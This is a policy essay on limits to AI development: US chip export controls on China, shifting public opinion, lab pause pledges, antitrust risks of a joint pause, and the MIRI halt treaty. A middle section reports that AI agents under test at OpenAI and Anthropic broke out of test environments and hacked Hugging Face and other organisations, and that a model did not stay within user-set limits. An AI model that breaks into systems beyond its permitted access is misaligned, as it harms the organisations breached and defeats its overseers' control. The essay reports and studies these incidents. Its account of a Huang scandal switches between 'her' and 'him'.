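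Even these shares may overstate the loss. When Jefferies published its forecast, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue because the company already had more orders than it could fill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A company that can sell every chip it makes loses only the difference between the Chinese buyer's price and the next buyer's. Suppose Nvidia could sell 100,000 chips to China for $25,000 each or to an American firm for $24,000 each. Refusing the Chinese order would cost it $100 million, rather than the full $2.5 billion in lost Chinese sales.

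This reverses the argument from growing cost. As AI becomes more valuable, demand for chips rises in every country, and while production lags behind demand, an export limit costs the seller less. That would change if factories caught up or demand fell, because a company with unsold chips would fight much harder for the Chinese market. Nvidia's shares reached their lowest point in a year on 20 November, during a wider fall in technology stocks.

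Nvidia could still lose future sales that don't appear in its quarterly figures. If Chinese developers spend years writing software for Chinese chips, they may not return to Nvidia when the limit ends. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports suggest that this shift has already begun. They are meant to make China less dependent on American technology, a dependence that the American rules had turned into a weakness. Buyers usually return within weeks after an oil embargo is lifted, but an export limit on a technology may destroy the seller's market. A seller who expects that has reason to oppose the limit early, as American computer makers did.

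### Why the rules tightened again

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). That is the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), far less than a laboratory needs to train a frontier model. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Tencent's president said the change "sets everyone back in China".

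By 3 December, three bills in Congress had won the approval of every leader whose consent they needed. They were to go into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make exporters fit advanced chips with a means of tracking them, and the Match Act would restrict chip-making equipment. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to remove a milder measure from the same bill. The measure's sponsor says that Nvidia spent $5 million on the effort.

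A scandal partly explains this change. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to affairs, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for passing Nvidia chips to China. News reports said that American intelligence suspected her of spying. Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) credits the scandal with reviving the bills.

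But the three measures had strong support before the scandal, so it cannot explain why so many lawmakers wanted tighter limits. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, the month the H200 rule appeared (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). By July lawmakers were already moving all three measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The scandal probably improved the measures' chances and weakened the lobbyist who had done most to stop them.

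Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, describes controls that have expanded since 2022 "in fits and starts". The growing value of AI helps explain this expansion, since it gives a state more reason to deny AI to a rival. The loosenings of 2025 and 2026 do not look like a steady weakening of the controls. One came with a trade deal and the other after a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and in both cases the company with the most to gain had access to Trump.

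Chinese retaliation was a further cost, one that had little to do with the price of chips. China had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November 2026, and it threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Manufacturers that need those minerals would bear the cost of retaliation whether or not AI had become more useful. That cost helps to explain why Washington gave way in July 2025, when Nvidia's loss alone had not stopped the April ban.

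Some of the tightening may also be weaker in practice than it appears. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, complained in November about the "leakage" of chips to China and blamed the Commerce Department for delaying action against Megaspeed. Researchers have reported numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell in China. So counting rules makes the limit look stronger than it was, much as the text of the Iraq embargo did.

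The government also does not intend to hold the limit at one level. Bessent said he expected no change in the policy of allowing the H200. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump, in an interview that week, suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them. Such a policy keeps China a few years behind but lets the limit rise. It is easier to sustain than a fixed ceiling because the seller can expect to sell each generation eventually. But it would be little help to someone who feared a certain level of capability, since China would still reach that level a few years later.

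### What the allies did about equipment

Chips are easier to smuggle than the machines that make them. The most advanced of these machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light can also produce fairly advanced chips, but with more steps and more waste.

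The American rules of October 2022 restricted sales of many kinds of chip-making equipment, but for some months American firms bore most of the loss. Applied Materials and Lam Research each expected to lose up to about $2.5 billion in sales in the next year, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch licence requirements for the better deep-ultraviolet machines followed in September.

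The agreement did not shrink ASML's Chinese business at first. China's share of the company's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, as Chinese factories stocked up on the machines they could still buy. Reported figures for 2025 range from 29% to 33%, depending on what is counted, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. The partial limit therefore cost the allies little, and perhaps even earned them money, because it frightened customers into ordering early.

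The Match Act would take away much of what remains. It would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls, after which Washington would apply its own rules to their companies. In November the Dutch government rejected the bill, citing Dutch sovereignty and the risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Congress has softened one provision, so ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission instead of being banned from doing so.

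The Dutch have kept the controls they agreed to in 2023, but they object to bearing a higher cost. The H200 brought Nvidia 2% of its revenue in its best quarter, whereas ASML could lose 20% of its revenue. Like Jordan under the Iraq embargo, the Netherlands would bear an unusually large cost for its size, and it has little say in how large that cost becomes.

### How far the case transfers to a limit at home

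American users of AI lose almost nothing under these controls, and the January 2026 rule made protecting their supply of chips a condition of export. They would lose far more under a freeze, which might not get the same political support. Four years of chip controls have shown that American politicians will give up billions of dollars in sales to stay ahead of China. For the same reason, they would be less willing to support a freeze that stopped American laboratories, especially if they doubted that China was complying.

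Chinese companies offer a closer comparison, because they are the ones denied the chips. They rented chips in neighbouring countries, and some appear to have bought smuggled ones. Firms under a freeze might do the same if they wanted the forbidden technology badly enough, although Chinese firms had no duty to obey a foreign government's rule.

The Chinese government, by contrast, has imposed a limit on its own users. It held back hundreds of thousands of H200s that Washington had approved and that were already in Hong Kong, while Chinese companies were short of computing power. It accepted a visible and growing loss at home to build an independent chip industry. It also made exceptions, allowing several large internet companies to receive about 10,000 chips each. By December 2026 the limit had lasted less than a year, and Beijing had adopted it to become stronger in AI. It therefore shows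 that a government can make its own companies wait for better technology when it expects to benefit from the delay.

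## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and support for limits

AI caused nothing comparable to the Fukushima meltdowns in 2026, but the laboratories had several alarming incidents while their revenue was at a record high. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) If cost alone decides whether people accept a limit, laboratories and governments would be expected to keep refusing limits after these incidents. If visible danger renews the reason for bearing the cost, some of them would be expected to accept limits that they had rejected a few months earlier.

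The comparison is imperfect because executives' warnings, worries about jobs and an American election campaign came in the same months, and any of these could have changed minds without the break-ins. People also promise a lot after a fright, so what each party gave up is more reliable evidence than what it said.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety standards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new terms, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

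Its reason was that one careful company achieves little by stopping alone. Anthropic made the same case at greater length in June, in an essay on AI systems that could build their own successors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. But Anthropic also wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

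In the terms of the two-state game, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whatever its rivals did, but by 2026 it would pause only if they paused too. The first promise was easy to make when the company was small and its models were far from the danger it described. By 2026, keeping it could have cost billions of dollars. Anthropic blamed its competitors rather than its revenue, but a lead is worth more in a larger market, so the two reasons are hard to separate. Either way, the growing value of a lead had made the promise harder to keep, largely as one would expect from the argument from growing cost.

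The June offer came before the public knew of any break-in, so Anthropic's move towards a joint pause was not a response to that summer's alarm.

### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the company's systems and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). One of the two models involved was already public, but the other, which OpenAI used only for research, did most of the damage. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete a test of hacking skill, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. But OpenAI's investigation also found evidence that training had accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the break-in.

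On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests since April. More cases emerged as OpenAI reviewed its records. By late October it had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The break-ins did far less harm than a nuclear accident, and minor incidents at Japanese plants had done little to revive opposition to reactors. But those incidents released no radiation, whereas the break-ins involved a small loss of control, which is what people fear from AI. The agents entered systems that their developers had meant to keep them out of, although the developers could still switch the agents off.

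### How long the laboratories stopped

No laboratory stopped in 2023, when tens of thousands of people asked for a six-month pause, but two did temporarily in 2026. After the break-in, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models on research computers for any task in which they could execute code. The longer pauses mostly concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

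| Company | Began or announced | Length | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Other research and work on customer products |
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Several weeks | Riskier reinforcement learning and external cyber tests | Sales of released Claude models |
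| OpenAI | 20 September | 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | Open-ended | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it tested and hardened its research systems. The September pause began when a research model found a configuration error and briefly reached the internet. OpenAI restarted training and internal use on 1 October.

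Neither company took a released model off the market. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half between the second quarter and the third, and OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the August pause. The companies put off some future models for a few weeks and kept all their current income. Like a government in the first days of a freeze, they had therefore forgone almost no value.

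OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two timed pauses, in August and September, lasted 25 days in total, and a rough calculation gives an upper limit on the delay they caused. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months, as Felstead notes. If OpenAI made no progress during the pauses and never caught up, its models would afterwards manage tasks about 13% shorter than they otherwise would have. On the same assumptions, a one-year pause would leave them managing tasks one-eighth as long.

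The financial cost was just as modest. If OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion was growing by 70% a year, losing 25 days of growth would leave it a little under $2 billion, or less than 4%, lower until the company caught up. OpenAI probably lost less, because some research continued and it could use its computers for other work.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost more, relative to what OpenAI had already spent. The company had trained the model and planned its launch, so it could estimate the sales it lost each month without it. It decided against the release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits users set. But customers would not want such an agent in their own systems, and a second incident like the one at Hugging Face might have cost OpenAI more than the launch would have earned. A company can therefore hold back a faulty product for commercial reasons, without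 wanting to slow the technology. Even Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, said that firms must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them, according to a Reuters post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training its frontier models, so one restriction outlasted the pauses. Training without the internet is less convenient on every run, which makes this closer to a lasting limit than an 11-day stop is. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The company had evidently resumed training before it had found every weakness, although waiting for a perfect system would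 have meant waiting indefinitely.

OpenAI also started to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards each danger requires (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A rewrite can strengthen or weaken limits. Anthropic had removed its promise to pause when it rewrote its equivalent document.

### Whether the public became more worried

A good test of whether the break-ins changed public opinion would compare answers to the same question from before and after the summer of 2026, but the best repeated questions were asked only before it. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked American adults in April 2025 and again in March 2026 whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and the share who said no rose from 69% to 74%. In the same two polls, the share who thought that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests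 rose from 37% to 47%.

In Gallup's yearly survey (Gallup, 2026), the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. A yearly survey cannot isolate the effect of one summer, but the increase had begun by 2025. Support for regulation rose even earlier. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group that collects polls on regulation, cites a September 2024 poll in which 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 15 points more than in a similar poll the year before.

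People's unease therefore grew for at least two years without a famous accident. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use of AI had increased while opinions of it had worsened. This fits poorly with the argument from rising opportunity cost, which implies that people become less willing to restrict a technology as they get more out of it. Because unease was already growing, the break-ins also can't explain all the concern that pollsters found in the autumn.

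A poll taken after the break-ins found less worry about the pace of AI than an earlier poll by a different pollster. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans held that view in an Economist/YouGov poll from May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults at the end of September, after the break-ins and a month of warnings from executives. The difference probably comes from the method, since YouGov draws on people who volunteer for surveys, while NORC picks its panel at random. Still, if the break-ins had transformed opinion, the later figure would probably not be lower.

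Support for limits may have had little room to rise. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, based on a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, as news of the break-ins was coming out. When most people already favour caution, a frightening event is more likely to strengthen their feelings or get politicians' attention than to create a new majority.

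The break-ins do seem to have affected what people worry about. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jobs had dominated earlier debates about AI, but the poll is only weak evidence of a shift because there is no earlier result for the same question.

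### What people would give up for caution

A person who says AI is moving too fast may still refuse to accept worse medicine, a more expensive subscription or a Chinese lead in AI to slow it down. Pollsters have come a little closer to measuring what people would give up by including a tradeoff in the question.

In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about a temporary pause on AI that could outperform people at most tasks, in a question that mentioned no drawback (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 2025). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll from that December, which asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In mid-September 2026, Public First, polling for Politico, asked people in six Western countries whether AI was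 now good enough and should pause to reduce the risks, or should continue for the sake of "significant benefits". Digi24's Romanian account of the poll, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, gives the results by country.

| What the question set against caution | Poll | For caution | For continuing or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Verasight, July–August 2025 | 67% | 16% |
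| Staying ahead of countries like China | Balara, December 2025 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Benefits from more capable models | Digi24, September 2026 | 45–51% | 30–40% |

Support was lowest when the question named benefits, although the last poll came after the break-ins and the others came before. The samples and wording differ too much to say by how many points mentioning the benefits reduced support. "Careful development" is also a milder demand than a pause, which helps explain why it polled so well against competition with China.

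Public First questioned over 2,000 people in each of the six countries between 13 and 15 September. Among Americans who had voted for Trump in 2024, 44% chose the pause and 40% chose to continue, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax. Nearly half of Trump voters also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In several of the six countries, a majority would accept falling behind for the sake of safety. Most of those countries are already behind, so their citizens would not be giving up a lead.

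Even the Politico question didn't name a specific benefit or say what people would give up. People might have answered differently if asked about a specific cure. CBS News found in September that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but wanted to slow its development, not stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*). A slowdown lets respondents keep both the advances and the caution, while a freeze would make them choose between the two.

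In the October poll, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, so some people must have held both opinions. They might vote for a limit that applied to everyone and still be annoyed by its effect on their own work.

People who answered the polls on slowing down AI did not have to name a sum. Pollsters could approximate willingness to pay more closely by telling respondents what the next model could do, then asking how large a yearly payment would persuade them to wait for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did something similar for existing chatbots.

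### An agreement that may be illegal

If each laboratory would stop only when the others did, they would have to stop together. In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to back a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if laboratories spent it on safety work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

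Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs hope to represent subscribers across the country. In effect, they were asking a court to treat the value lost to a slowdown as an injury. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

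Felstead had explained in June why such an agreement would be risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts condemn the agreement without weighing the two. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, since the companies would promise one another not to develop or sell better products.

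Courts might not accept safety as an excuse either. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on outsiders, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this. The company would face years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

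His most troubling point is that the terms a pause needs in order to hold also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. These terms are firm commitments, inspections, a duty to report problems and a penalty for anyone who breaks the agreement. In the repeated game, parties cooperate because they can detect and punish defection. American law makes it legally risky for companies to build the means to do this, and leaves them with vague statements of intent that nobody can enforce.

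Amodei foresaw the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one. A law that required every developer to stop at a given threshold would remove most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Governments would then make the decision.

### The objections of smaller firms

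Like the subscribers, some AI developers expected to lose from a joint slowdown. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that the institute's best model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the whole industry froze, he said, whoever had the strongest model that day would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the labs with the most computing power, capital and customers. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* includes both statements and a warning from Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, that firms shut out of a market must sell themselves to the leader or close.

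Bellamy's objection is strong against a rule that stops every laboratory where it stands, but much weaker against a ceiling on capability. Under a ceiling at today's frontier, a firm six months behind could train for another six months and catch up with the leaders, who could not advance in the meantime. Anthropic's stated fear was that a slowdown would let others catch up. The leaders and the followers cannot both be right about the same rule, and their complaints mostly show how much its wording would matter.

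Frosst's point about capital and customers still holds despite this reply. A follower that caught up in capability would still have to win customers from well-known companies, and its model would be no better than theirs. But when several firms sell equally good models, they have to compete on price, which would hurt all of them and benefit their customers.

A government rule would answer the complaint that the largest companies were writing the rules for themselves, though those companies could still lobby over its terms. Perplexity, an AI search company, recommended scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. Perplexity and the other firms that object warrant the same scepticism, since they stand to gain if the frontier stays open.

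### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports. This is close to the two-state game's assumption that the loser gets nothing, which makes a pause harder to keep. He also denied the danger, saying that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The reply that growing danger will build support for limits assumes that the people in charge will accept the evidence, but an incident that frightens engineers won't change White House policy if the president thinks they are exaggerating.

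China's government also rejected the idea. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the Americans of fearmongering and confrontation, and the state newspaper China Daily likened the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing its guest list. Beijing had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and his essay aimed to slow China's progress as well as pace the American laboratories. In the two-state game, a clear gap can leave the leader willing to pause while the laggard prefers to race, and a plan that keeps the gap open gives the laggard even less reason to join.

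Amodei had also seen this problem, and wrote that any agreement with China must be either impossible to cheat on or limited enough that cheating "would not be militarily existential". A limited agreement leaves little to gain from cheating, so it can survive weaker inspections. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, went further and proposed that both countries stop training and releasing new models until they were sure they could control them.

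The two governments agreed to something far less demanding. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two countries, but neither side had to stop anything. Such a channel might make a later agreement easier, because governments that tell each other about accidents learn how far they can believe each other. However, it would be just as useful if both countries were racing as fast as they could.

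On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The president had called the danger a hoax, so the accord was a concession to public worry, though a small one. The companies had already offered more. Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised outside evaluators permanent access to their systems at the level of an employee. The evaluators' findings could embarrass both companies, but they would not delay a model unless somebody acted on them.

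Trump had also announced plans for an official AI force. In Congress, lawmakers responded to the break-ins with proposals that included an AI Kill Switch Act, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's website. New York had finished its law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, in the spring, before the break-ins. The law takes effect in January 2027 and may well affect how laboratories handle the next incident.

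Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause and invited the leading laboratories to discuss how the European Union could help. Europe has almost no frontier developers apart from the French company Mistral, so it would lose less than the United States if the leaders paused, and it might even gain from a ceiling on capability. European governments had held firm on Russian oil when doing so was expensive. Their support for pacing AI may have been sincere, but it had not required a comparable expense.

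Party politics helps explain why so many worried citizens got so little. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But only 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party. About eight in ten thought it very important to keep AI under human control. A politician can ignore them at little political risk as long as the other party seems no better.

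### Who paid, and whether the worry lasted

OpenAI made the clearest sacrifice by delaying research and giving up a launch. The financial loss was small for a company of its size, and no rival had to do the same. Anthropic also paused some of its work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, made one of the larger personal sacrifices when he resigned from Anthropic in September, before his shares had vested, to warn that AI could soon kill everyone. Governments and other chief executives issued statements of support that did not require anyone to give anything up.

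This is some evidence for the reply from growing danger. Although the industry ignored a request for a six-month pause in 2023, it stopped parts of its work in 2026, when stopping meant losing much more progress. But the companies paused so that training could continue safely, and they resumed once they had repaired the fault. Pausing for repairs does not amount to supporting limits on AI, and 11 days is far shorter than the freeze lasting years that some people hoped fear would sustain.

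Public concern had not faded by October, three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, but that is a short time compared with the decade for which most Japanese opposed restarting nuclear reactors. New disclosures, largely from the laboratories and their evaluators, kept the subject in the news, and Japan's experience suggests that concern would fade without them. If those reports became rarer or duller, the public would have less to react to, whether or not the danger had shrunk.

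Local opposition to data centres may last longer than fear of rogue agents. In the October poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, and even more opposed building them near their own homes. Data centres also became an issue in several major election races. Like the people of Niigata, those who live near data centres put up with the nuisance but get little of the benefit. A town can refuse a building permit without the agreement of the US or Chinese government. But refusing permits is an imprecise way to limit frontier AI, because the same building can train a new model or run an old one, and the developer can look for another town.

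In November, investors bought Anthropic's shares at a price based on expectations of years of rapid growth, two months after its chief executive had called for slower progress. Attention in Washington moved to Nvidia and its Chinese customers. The three AI bills that were being added to the defence bill in early December would restrict what China can buy, but would not slow any laboratory in the United States.

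## A halt treaty and pacing rules designed to last

Several proposals, unlike the chip bills, would restrict American laboratories directly. Some would halt progress until researchers can show that continuing is safe, and others would slow it by about a year.

The costs of these two kinds of limit would grow at very different rates. In the earlier example of a freeze with slow adoption, the yearly loss grows from $50 billion to $463 billion by the third year, or from 25% to 58% of what AI would have been worth. If governments lift the freeze after one year and the old growth rate returns, the third year's loss is only $200 billion. The loss still rises each year because everything arrives late, but it stays at 25% of what AI would have been worth.

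### What the halt treaty would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a detailed plan for a halt. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research towards more capable general AI, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

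Existing models would stay in use, but the treaty's ceiling on training compute is lower than what some of them took to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A laboratory could not retrain even these models from scratch on newer data, so the treaty is stricter than a freeze at today's frontier.

The authors want the halt to last until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. The cost of a halt depends heavily on its length. At roughly the growth rate that Moll and Imas expect, AI would make the economy about 7.5% larger after three years and 44% larger after fifteen, although existing models would provide some of that gain even during a halt.

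The draft concedes that a halt would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. It also admits that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. It argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable.

### Why the ceiling would have to fall

The treaty limits computing operations, but the danger depends on what a model can do. As algorithms improve, the same capability takes fewer operations. The draft uses a historical estimate that this number falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP now would need 10^24/27, or about 3.7 × 10^22, in three years. A ceiling that stayed at 10^24 would by then allow much more capable models.

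The next table includes slower and faster rates to show how much the results depend on the rate. The third column gives the time that 16 H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, would need at half their theoretical speed. Today they would need about four years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed in three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 4 years | Never |
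| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6 months | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days | 4.2 |
| 5 times | 8 × 10^21 | 12 days | 2.9 |

Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself made training 7.2 times as efficient, a gain that ordinarily takes about two years. Inspectors might get no warning of another discovery like that.

This is why the draft bans research as well as training. If the ban worked completely, the first row of the table would apply and the ceiling could stay where it was. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, but ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

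If the ban leaked, governments could either leave the ceiling alone, which would reduce the forgone value but let the danger grow, or keep lowering it until it covered universities, small companies and eventually people with powerful computers at home. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Lowering the ceiling would also remove one political advantage of an early freeze, that it takes nothing away from anyone. Each cut would forbid something that particular people had been doing legally the year before. When American officials faced a milder version of this problem with computer exports in the 1990s, they raised the limit so that ordinary machines stayed legal, whereas the treaty's officials would have to lower it.

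### Countries that stay outside

The authors do not expect every country to join at once. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

In a later post on incomplete membership, MIRI lists ways outsiders could weaken the coalition. Researchers could move abroad. Companies outside could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments to stay out. A member could secretly move its research to a country without inspectors. Small countries might hesitate to join because the cost of monitoring would be large relative to their economies. Most of these pressures would increase as the forbidden models became more valuable.

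The post's main answer is control of the chip supply. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and three companies dominate the market for the memory they use. A coalition that included these suppliers could refuse to sell to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying its hardware. MIRI concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but it expects this to take many years.

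MIRI compares its plan with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and cites North Korea as an example of how the world punishes a country that breaks the rules. North Korea suffered for its decision but still got the weapons. Such a failure would matter more with superintelligence, because MIRI believes a single reckless project anywhere could kill everyone.

### Four ways to slow a laboratory

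Pacing rules allow development to continue. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, sets out four options for American regulators.

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. Regulators could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so they would have little reason to disguise other research as safety.
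3. A rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if they finished training it some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. A cap on risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

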